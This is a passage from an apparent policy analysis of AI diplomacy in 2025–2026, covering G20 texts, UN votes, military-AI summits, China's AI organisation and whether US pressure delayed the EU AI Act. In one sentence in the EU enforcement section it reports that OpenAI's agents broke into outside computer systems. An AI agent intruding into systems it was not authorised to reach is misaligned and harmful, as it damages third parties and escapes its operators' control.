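Lutnick hinted that the negotiations were difficult, saying that people sometimes "stay out of consensus to make a point" but that this time they had dealt with the subject instead of letting politics take over. He called the result "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). He did not say in either remark how the United States overcame the objections.

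The public reports describe no threat or conditional offer linked to the wording. The White House official spoke of pressing members, but on this evidence the Americans proposed a draft, argued for it and used their advantages as chair. The Star's report mentions US tariffs and other measures intended to get the EU to relax its digital rules, but does not connect them with Chapel Hill. A European negotiator would have known about those measures, as in every other negotiation with Washington that year.

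Other G20 meetings in 2026 suggest that members felt able to refuse. At about the same time, China accepted only part of a finance ministers' statement because it disliked passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). On 31 October the foreign ministers ended two days of talks in Atlanta without a joint communiqué, according to EconoTimes' *G20 Ministers End Atlanta Talks Without Consensus on Several Security Issues* (2026), which cited the Associated Press. The outcome in Chapel Hill is better explained by how little signatories gave up in agreeing to the AI text than by fear of Washington, which should have had some effect in Atlanta as well.

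That explanation works best for China, which can retaliate against American penalties. A middle-sized economy that depends on American chips and trade might have been more cautious, and its private objections would be hard to detect. Canada is the only such country known to have announced a different aim beforehand, and it joined the consensus.

### The Miami declaration

The ministers' texts are a step towards the leaders' summit at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December. The Star reported in September that leaders would be asked to formally adopt the Carolina Principles.

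Negotiations over the leaders' declaration had been difficult for months. After sherpas met in Washington at the end of June, two anonymous delegates said the United States had "pressed to strip the text of language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender" (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). They said it also wanted to limit the summit to migration, terrorism, cross-border crime, foreign investment and what Washington calls "fair trade". One complained that the Americans had been drafting language that favoured their own interests over those of smaller, developing economies. The White House and the State Department did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

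The delegates described what a host with a veto can do to a draft. They did not report penalties for disagreeing or list AI among the subjects in dispute.

By early December the main known dispute was about trade. The Russian newspaper Izvestia published an interview with Marat Berdyev, the Russian envoy who had called the draft well advanced, alongside a claim that the United States wanted the declaration to legitimise Trump's tariff wars and that other members were opposed. In the interview, RIA Novosti reported, Berdyev said Russia was proposing specific solutions.

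*Последний раунд перед Майами* (2026), published by the Russian site Life.ru, reports that Washington wanted the G20 to accept trade restrictions that one country imposes alone, on the grounds that others use forced labour or subsidise excess production. It also reports that Washington wanted to revise the World Trade Organization's most-favoured-nation rule, under which a member must generally offer all other members the same tariffs. Without that rule, the United States could more easily raise tariffs on some countries and lower them for others. These claims come from Russian media, and Russia has an interest in presenting Washington as isolated.

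Sherpas were due to hold a final round of talks on 11 and 12 December. None of these accounts mentions a dispute over AI, as one would expect if leaders intend to reuse wording their ministers have already accepted. But Berdyev did not say that trade was the only unresolved subject, and a delegation that wants something on trade could still reopen the AI passage so that it has something to concede in return.

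Washington has kept control of the G20 guest list. As of 30 October, the list still excluded South Africa and included Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). On 3 December, РИА Новости relayed press reports that the hosts had also not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

If the trade dispute prevents a joint declaration, the ministers' texts will stand without the leaders' endorsement. If the leaders adopt the Carolina Principles, American negotiators can quote the sentence on national sovereignty when Britain, the next chair, proposes its compact on human control of AI, and British negotiators can quote the second half of the same sentence in reply.

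## The United Nations, military AI and China's rival organisation

The United States chairs the G20 this year and could veto its texts in any year. It has less control over texts in the UN General Assembly, where it has one of 193 votes, and at the summits on military AI, where it is one of many participants. If American pressure explains why other governments accept weak texts, close allies should be following the United States in these forums too, but on most texts they haven't.

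### How the UN's panel and dialogue began

In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating two bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members, who review existing research and report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss policy, with companies, researchers and campaigners also attending. Governments had promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, while Joe Biden was still president.

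The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* says the European Union welcomed the consensus and mentions no American objection. The US delegation did object to another item that morning, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. It demanded a recorded vote and cast the only vote against.

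Washington could have done the same over AI. It may not yet have minded the two bodies enough to do so, or it may have stayed quiet in return for changes to the text. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, so other governments had asked it for concessions, but it didn't name them. A month later Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI.

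### 117 votes to 2

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members from a list drawn up by Secretary-General António Guterres. The United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions.

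Paraguay was the only country to vote with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, though Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to one member, an expert nominated by Russia. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to the Associated Press report *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (WTOP, 2026).

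Several allies also publicly supported the panel. The EU welcomed it in a statement made on behalf of Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea as well. Britain was more guarded and urged the panel's members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements, but it did not question whether the panel should exist.

The tally leaves out 72 countries that did not vote. Some may have stayed away because this was the easiest way to avoid annoying either Washington or everyone else. Turnout had been higher ten weeks earlier, when 177 countries voted on a resolution about military AI. Argentina, which had sided with the United States on one of the military texts, neither opposed the panel nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or took no part. But turnout varies a lot between meetings, and only 134 countries took part in an August vote unrelated to AI, on the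 former Soviet republics.

### Geneva in July, New York in September

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Washington took part. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The European Commission's representative argued for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

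At the same meeting, the panel presented its first report, which warned that AI agents' capacity for software work was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged. But the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. So far, that makes the American charge of overreach harder to sustain against the panel. The dialogue's purpose is more openly political, since the Assembly set it up to help strengthen global AI governance.

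The preparations for Geneva gave some evidence of what governments want when Washington is not running the meeting. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports the view that many governments would have preferred a text like the New Delhi declaration even if the United States had not objected.

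The dialogue's future is less secure than the panel's. The panel's members serve until February 2029, while the Assembly has so far approved only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Renewing the dialogue will require another negotiation, and Washington can withhold its support again. Experts at a Brookings meeting in July agreed that American engagement would improve any international forum's chances of progress.

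By the UN General Assembly in September, the American position had few supporters. Gold described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that American AI development must accelerate without government ground rules.

The United States was much less isolated two months later. On 25 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Its sponsors wanted to affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development. The United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft still has to go to the full Assembly.

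The available evidence does not establish that American pressure led the EU to object. In February the EU had publicly welcomed the panel after the United States denounced it. At the New Delhi summit the EU reportedly withheld support from projects that duplicated existing UN work. It may have seen a new text on AI governance as more duplication, since the Assembly had created two bodies for the subject a year earlier. The votes do show how much the EU's position matters. The United States lost by 115 votes in February, when only Paraguay joined its objection, and by 22 in November, when the EU also objected.

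### The military AI summit in Spain

Countries choose whether to sign the texts produced at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), as they do at the general AI summits. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, more than 50 countries endorsed the first text, at The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both, while China endorsed only the first.

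The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed a commitment to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The commitment was the first REAIM text that neither country supported. RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit.

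More governments joined later. RSIS counted 40 endorsers at the end of February, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, still far fewer than in Seoul.

One of the two explanations attendees gave Reuters for the low number does not involve Washington. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while adversaries did not. He said Russia and China were moving very fast.

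The other explanation, which several delegates gave, is that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of the alliance, had made some countries hesitant to sign. This is the best evidence from any of these forums that American behaviour kept other countries from signing a text, but the delegates did not describe a threat. A government might have feared offending Washington, or it might have been unwilling to adopt principles for its forces before knowing whether the Americans they would fight beside accepted the same principles.

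The list of endorsers fits either reading. Five EU members are missing from it: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and depend heavily on American military protection, so they had more to lose than Portugal or Ireland from a quarrel with Washington. They had also decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because of the danger from Russia, which suggests they had their own reasons to be wary of new limits on weapons. But fear of Russia or Washington did not stop every country from signing. Finland and Ukraine both signed, as did all eight European countries that Trump had threatened with tariffs in January over Greenland.

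### Votes on weapons

The General Assembly voted on three texts about military AI on 1 December 2025, and the United States opposed all of them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that the countries voting with it varied between the texts.

The first text, proposed by Mexico, concerned the systems that control nuclear weapons. Its supporters demanded that humans keep control of these systems, including any that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, Russia and North Korea voted against it with the United States. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained.

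Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably objected less to the principle than to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals.

Britain and France did not vote with the United States on the other two texts. One, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, dealt with military AI in general and set up informal talks in Geneva in 2026. It passed by 167 votes to 5. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting against it, and no NATO ally abstained. The other, on autonomous weapons that select and attack targets, passed by 164 votes to 6. The same five countries and Belarus voted against it, and Poland and Turkey were among the seven that abstained.

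On the same day, Britain and France voted with Washington on nuclear command and differently from it on the other two texts. A country's own weapons predicted its vote better than its alliance did. American pressure is also an unlikely explanation for the votes of Russia and North Korea, which, like the United States, opposed all three texts.

Washington did better on autonomous weapons, in a forum where it had a veto. In November 2026 governments discussed them under the UN convention on particularly harmful conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They agreed to develop rules by 2028, according to the Associated Press report in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The version in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree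 to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Arab News names only Russia in its summary, so it is hard to say which of the two did more to weaken the result.

A year earlier, the same two countries had been on the losing side of a 164–6 vote on the same weapons. They had not won over many governments since, but they did not need to in the later talks.

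### China's organisation and its members

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. He invited other countries to help write inclusive rules. The organisation was to offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models.

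On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. It establishes an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai to promote "international cooperation and global governance" of AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but no Western country. Ten were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

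Seven more countries signed on 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University (2026). Mchunu (2026) reports that in November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China had ratified the agreement and the organisation had 38 founding members.

Few countries can therefore have signed since August, when news broke of the draft American letter about joining. The letter may have deterred some, but Beijing may also have stopped accepting founding members, and governments keen to join had good reason to do so in July.

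The absence of American allies from China's AI organisation is little evidence of US pressure either. Japan and the EU have many reasons of their own to stay out of an organisation based in Shanghai, and both have been willing to defy Washington over the UN. Countries less suspicious of China joined despite American disapproval.

The benefits of joining the organisation are still vague. Experts at the July Brookings discussion described it as more an exercise in appearances than a set of clear commitments. They thought China had helped poorer countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

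### What Beijing gains from the UN, and what it refuses

Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly and often negotiate as "the Group of 77 and China". When they want more access to AI, China can take their side and be fairly sure of winning the vote. In February the Chinese representative asked the new panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China gave up nothing by asking, and the request matched what most governments later said they wanted.

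China also gives up little by supporting the UN's two bodies. The panel cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory or order a Chinese company to publish its safety tests, and both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Each American objection also helps Beijing present itself as the more cooperative power. Guterres attended the signing of China's agreement in July, five months after the United States tried to stop the Assembly from endorsing his list of experts.

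China has been far more cautious about texts that might limit its own forces. It endorsed neither the Seoul nor the A Coruña text on military AI, and it abstained on the Assembly's resolutions on nuclear command and on autonomous weapons. Its record on military texts is milder than that of the United States, since it mostly abstained where the United States voted no, but it has been about as reluctant to accept commitments. China supports international rules on AI mainly where they would not bind it, while the United States is at least open about disliking them.

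### What Trump and Xi agreed

Washington has objected to international agreements on AI, but it made one with China. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and said they would hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

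The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel or what either side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep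 humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The detailed account of the military promise comes from Bessent, who was presenting it as one of the trip's main achievements. Each side can also decide for itself which operations count as "major". Even so, the principle is close to that of the nuclear resolution the United States had voted against a year before. Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

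Washington is evidently willing to discuss the dangers of AI with a rival that could harm it, as long as the two governments settle the terms between themselves. In bilateral talks, no majority can outvote the United States and no secretariat can claim a role afterwards. The United States also did not trade away its chip controls. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding.

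### Which allies broke with Washington, and what it cost them

| Date | Text or decision | US position | Result | Allies and close partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | UN panel and dialogue | Did not call a vote | Adopted by consensus | EU welcomed it |
| 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Against | 118–9, 44 abstentions | Britain, France and Israel also against |
| 1 December 2025 | Military AI in general | Against | 167–5, 5 abstentions | Only Israel also against |
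| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Against | 164–6, 7 abstentions | Israel against; Poland and Turkey abstained |
| February 2026 | REAIM principles, A Coruña | Did not endorse | 45 endorsers on Spain's list | Most of Europe, Japan and South Korea endorsed |
| 12 February 2026 | Members of the UN panel | Against | 117–2, 2 abstentions | Ukraine abstained over a Russian expert |
| November 2026 | Autonomous weapons talks | Opposed stronger terms | Weak text by consensus | Had to accept what every member would |
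| 25 November 2026 | Committee draft on AI governance | Objected | 79–57, 47 abstentions | EU also objected |

Israel comes closest to supporting the United States consistently, but only on weapons. It opposed all three military resolutions, yet joined the EU's statement welcoming the scientific panel. Other allies sided with Washington only when they shared its interest, as Britain and France did over nuclear weapons.

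There is little sign that the United States punished governments for supporting the UN's work on AI. Tanner and colleagues list ten new partners that joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and three of them would have been among the most likely targets. Costa Rica had helped Spain to steer the panel's founding resolution through the Assembly. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Geneva dialogue less than two weeks after the country joined. The Netherlands had started the REAIM summits and sponsored the resolution on military AI.

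A private penalty is still possible. But no public account describes American officials asking allies to vote against the panel, let alone threatening them, so the allies' votes don't show that they resisted American pressure.

A dispute over shipping shows how the United States can campaign at the UN. In October 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, were about to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Marco Rubio and two cabinet colleagues publicly threatened the charge's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, with Greece and Cyprus abstaining in defiance of the EU's position. The United States had no veto there either. It could probably have won more than one vote against a panel of scientists if it had been willing to make the same threats.

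## Whether declarations and pressure have changed national rules

AI summit declarations are not binding, but officials, legislators and companies may still adopt their wording. American pressure would instead give a government a reason to drop or delay a planned rule.

### What came of Bletchley and Seoul

The summit declarations did not cause the earliest AI safety institutes. Sunak announced Britain's institute a week before the Bletchley summit and built it out of a taskforce his government had set up that spring. Ritchie and colleagues treat both the institute and the summit as responses to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. Japan opened an institute in February 2024 and Canada promised money for one that April, both before leaders in Seoul endorsed the idea. The summits probably helped the idea spread, since governments needed an institute to join the international network.

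The promises companies made at Seoul had a clearer effect. Before the Paris summit, the 16 signatories were to publish their plans for managing severe risks. By March 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with such a plan. Ten of them were among the original 16, counting xAI, which had published only a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, so the promises could have prompted at most seven of the ten. Most of those seven appeared in the two weeks before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

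These plans have since gained some legal force. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must write one, and a California law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish one. Legislators could have taken the idea from Anthropic, which published the first such plan in 2023, so the Seoul summit may have done more to spread the plans among companies than to get them into law.

Governments did less with their own Seoul plan for risk thresholds, which the Paris statement left out.

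The OECD's 2019 AI principles predate the summit declarations and have influenced legislation more than any of them. The principles are not binding, but EU legislators based the AI Act's definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's. Ritchie and colleagues also found that British officials drew on the principles for years, including in guidance on automated decisions in 2023. Britain had sat on the working groups that developed the principles, so its officials were partly following advice they had helped to write. The OECD text was useful because legislators could copy its definition into a bill, which they could not do with a sentence praising "trusted AI".

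No law or regulator is publicly known to have relied on the Paris statement, the New Delhi declaration or the G20's Carolina Principles. The principles are only three months old, and MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, thought they could shape how major economies regulate AI. But they have not yet restrained the European Commission, which said nine days after the Chapel Hill meeting that it could order AI models off the market.

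### What researchers have found about promises that bind nobody

*Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (von Furstenberg and Daniels, 1992) scored how far each G7 government had fulfilled about 200 measurable economic promises from earlier summit communiqués. The average score was roughly 31%. Governments did much better on trade and energy than on inflation or growth, which they control less directly. Britain and Canada scored highest, and France and the United States lowest.

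A score like this measures compliance, not influence, so a government that promises what it was going to do anyway will get a perfect score. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance often means an agreement required little. This applies especially to AI declarations, which commit governments to so little that it would be hard to break one.

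Case studies can better identify causes by following a decision from the international meeting to the national ministry. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff edited 14 of them in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), and found that non-binding agreements sometimes changed behaviour more than treaties did. The best example was the North Sea, where ministers from the surrounding countries declared in 1987 that they would cut certain pollutants by about half between 1985 and 1995. Because the text was not a treaty, they could agree on it quickly and accept a target they were not certain of meeting. They met again every few years and compared results. Most countries reached the target for phosphorus but not for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms.

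Making a text binding does not guarantee results either. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined 224 evaluations of treaties. Agreements on trade and finance usually worked, while those on human rights, the environment and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed to help.

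The North Sea declaration had a numerical target, a deadline and a follow-up meeting where ministers could be embarrassed for missing the target. The AI summits also have follow-up meetings, but each host has chosen a new theme, and governments have set themselves almost no targets. The companies that made commitments at Seoul did have a deadline, and several met it at the last minute. On this evidence, the change in wording between Bletchley and New Delhi probably had little direct effect on national law, because the Bletchley text wasn't specific enough to have had much effect.

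### What would prove that American pressure worked

Four things together would make a convincing case that Washington changed another country's rule:

1. a dated American demand about that rule;
2. a cost or reward that US officials tied to it;
3. a change soon afterwards;
4. no domestic cause that would have been enough by itself.

Canada's digital services tax meets all four. The government dropped it on Sunday 29 June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks and threatened new tariffs, and a day before the first payments were due. Canadian business groups had opposed the tax for years, but the government had resisted them, and the finance minister had said earlier that month that the tax would go ahead. Nothing else that happened that weekend explains the reversal.

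The table applies the same test to AI rules, with the tax included for comparison.

| Case | Dated US demand | Linked cost or reward | Change soon after | No sufficient domestic cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | Yes | Yes | Yes, in two days | Yes |
| EU delay of high-risk AI rules | Yes, to pause the whole Act | Partly; a later offer concerned digital rules in general | Partly; seven months later | No |
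| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | None reported | No; they took effect on time | Not applicable |
| Britain's postponed AI bill | None known | None known for the bill | Delay began before Trump took office | No |
| South Korea's AI law | None known for this law | Only for platform rules | No; it took effect on time | Not applicable |
| Canada's abandoned AI bill | None known | None known | Lapsed before Trump took office | No |

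The second column of scores is the least reliable, because officials can make threats in private. The fourth point is also hard to meet. If European companies and Washington both wanted a delay, and either would have been enough to get it, Washington gets no credit. But without that requirement, almost any retreat from regulation since January 2025 would count as an American victory.

### How the EU came to delay part of the AI Act

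The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Its rules for high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps the police, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments passed that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | EU leaders | Called for less red tape and a "simplification revolution" |
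| February 2025 | European Commission | Said it would drop a proposed law on liability for harm from AI |
| April 2025 | United States | Asked the Commission to pause the Act or fix the code of practice |
| April 2025 | European standards bodies | Missed the original deadline for technical standards |
| June 2025 | DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby | Published detailed proposals for simplifying the Act |
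| July 2025 | More than 40 European companies | Asked for a two-year pause; the Commission refused |
| 2 August 2025 | European Commission | Let the duties of general-purpose model developers begin |
| 19 November 2025 | European Commission | Proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
| 24 November 2025 | US Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Offered lower steel tariffs in return for looser digital rules |
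| June 2026 | European Parliament and EU governments | Approved the delay |
| August 2026 | European Commission | Gained power to enforce the rules on models and sent its first questions |

EU leaders had begun asking for lighter regulation before Trump took office. The Council of the EU traces the amendments to October 2024, when leaders asked for action on two reports about Europe's weak competitiveness, one of them by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi. The dates also count against American pressure as the reason the Commission dropped the liability law. The Commission made that decision on the day of JD Vance's speech in Paris, too early to be responding to it, and said it saw no prospect of governments and Parliament agreeing.

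The official reason for delaying the high-risk rules was that Europe wasn't ready to apply them. Companies that followed detailed technical standards were supposed to be presumed to comply with the Act. *Europe's regulatory double bind* (Perugini) points out that the standards were due in April 2025 and that none had official recognition by June 2026. Few countries had appointed the bodies that would certify products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's consultations found the same problems, along with higher compliance costs than expected. The Commission estimated that a later start would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

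Missing standards made a delay convenient, but delaying was still a choice. Companies may comply with the Act by other means, and the Commission can write stopgap specifications itself. The Commission also skipped a separate impact assessment on the grounds that the amendments were "technical in nature", which consumer and civil rights groups disputed.

European companies also pressed for changes to the Act. Those that signed the July letter included Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) dates the lobby's campaign for simplification to early 2025. Niestadt reports that telecoms companies wanted a longer delay than the Commission proposed, with the rules starting a year after the standards were ready. These demands weren't wholly independent of the United States, since large American technology companies also belong to DIGITALEUROPE. But machinery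 makers and banks had their own reasons to complain, and the final law exempts machinery from direct application of the Act, which helps German manufacturers more than it helps OpenAI.

### The evidence of American influence in Brussels

In April 2025, Washington asked the EU for a pause until it had dealt with US objections, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. The Commission stood by the Code of Practice, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. It refused a pause in July, but in November it proposed one for the high-risk rules.

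This reversal is the best evidence that Washington had some effect. The Commission already knew in July that the standards were late. Between then and the reversal, the EU reached a trade agreement with Trump that it had reason to protect. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a *Financial Times* report published in the *Irish Times*, quoted a senior EU official as saying Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. It also reported that officials feared provoking retaliation, including over weapons and intelligence for Ukraine.

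The reversal was less abrupt than it looks, because the question of a pause was still open in the summer of 2025. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that summer that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, would decide on a possible pause by late August. "Engaging" could mean taking instructions, explaining a decision already made, or something in between.

The EU's choice of which rules to delay is also evidence against US pressure as the cause. The American letter was mainly about general-purpose models, a market that US companies lead. In mid-2025 CEPA's *The Washington Effect* described a delay of 12 to 24 months to both the rules for those models and the high-risk rules as the most likely outcome. The EU postponed only the high-risk rules and, according to National Law Review, kept the original timetable for the duties on model developers.

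Similarly, an early draft of the amendments would have given generative AI systems already on the market an extra year to comply with the duty to label AI-generated content, according to The Irish Times. The Commission proposed six months, and the final law allows three, so any concession to American companies shrank at each stage. Legislators also used the amendments to ban AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

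Lutnick made the most explicit offer five days after the Commission had published its proposal. In Brussels on 24 November, he urged a "balanced approach" to digital regulation in order to secure lower steel and aluminium tariffs, according to the US Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels*. The United States was charging a 50% tariff on European steel. This public offer was clearly pressure, but it concerned digital rules in general and came too late to have caused the proposal. Virkkunen responded by stressing the importance of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, Euronews reported. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the EU's digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

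The offer could have influenced the European Parliament and national governments, because they did not approve the delay until the following June. But the AI Act does not seem to have been Washington's main concern by then. Perugini quotes Jacob Helberg saying in April 2026 that the Digital Markets Act caused "90 percent of issues" between the US and the EU.

Perugini concludes that public sources cannot settle how much each cause mattered. They do support the view that the EU would probably still have delayed the high-risk rules without any American pressure, because its own leaders and companies wanted relief and its standards bodies had given them a respectable reason. Fear of a quarrel with Washington may have made the delay longer or easier to approve. There is little sign that it changed the rules for the most advanced models.

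### What the Commission went on enforcing

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, test their models, order changes and impose the Act's fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

On 23 July the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU, accusing it of "robbing" American companies, as CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reported. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs.

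A month later, the Commission sent its first questions under the new AI powers anyway. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first request to 24 August. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, during the Chapel Hill meeting, though some accounts say it sent them then. More than 30 companies received them. The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, a Commission spokesman said in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star.

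On 11 September the same spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into outside computer systems that summer. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a possible recall over specific incidents.

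The Commission risks little by asking questions and issuing warnings, and it has announced no fine on an American developer under these rules. A fine would be much stronger evidence that it was willing to risk retaliation over AI. But the Commission began using the rules within weeks of a new tariff threat, which it would be unlikely to have done if it had agreed to shelve them for Washington.

### Britain's postponed AI bill

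The UK's Labour government, elected in July 2024, planned to publish a bill with its promised AI rules by Christmas but missed that date, when Biden was still president. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill again, partly to stay close to the Trump administration. Later that year they decided to write a broader bill, which would also have to address the copyright dispute between AI companies and artists.

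No public account describes an American request to drop the bill, but British officials seem to have worried about Washington's reaction. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies.

Britain also had American cooperation and investment to lose. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement that covered joint research and common AI standards, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Talks on putting the agreement into effect later stalled and restarted. The unresolved disputes are about Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). An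 AI bill might have added a third dispute, but none of the reported American demands concerned such a bill.

Britain still had its digital tax as of October, even though Trump had threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. That makes it less likely that ministers dropped a popular AI bill merely to please him. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers also still could not agree in October 2026 on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. Burnham now wants an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter.

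Without Trump, Britain might well have had a bill on advanced models by now, since the original plan was narrow and had few opponents in Parliament. But the bill was already late, and no outsider forced ministers to add copyright to it.

### South Korea's AI law

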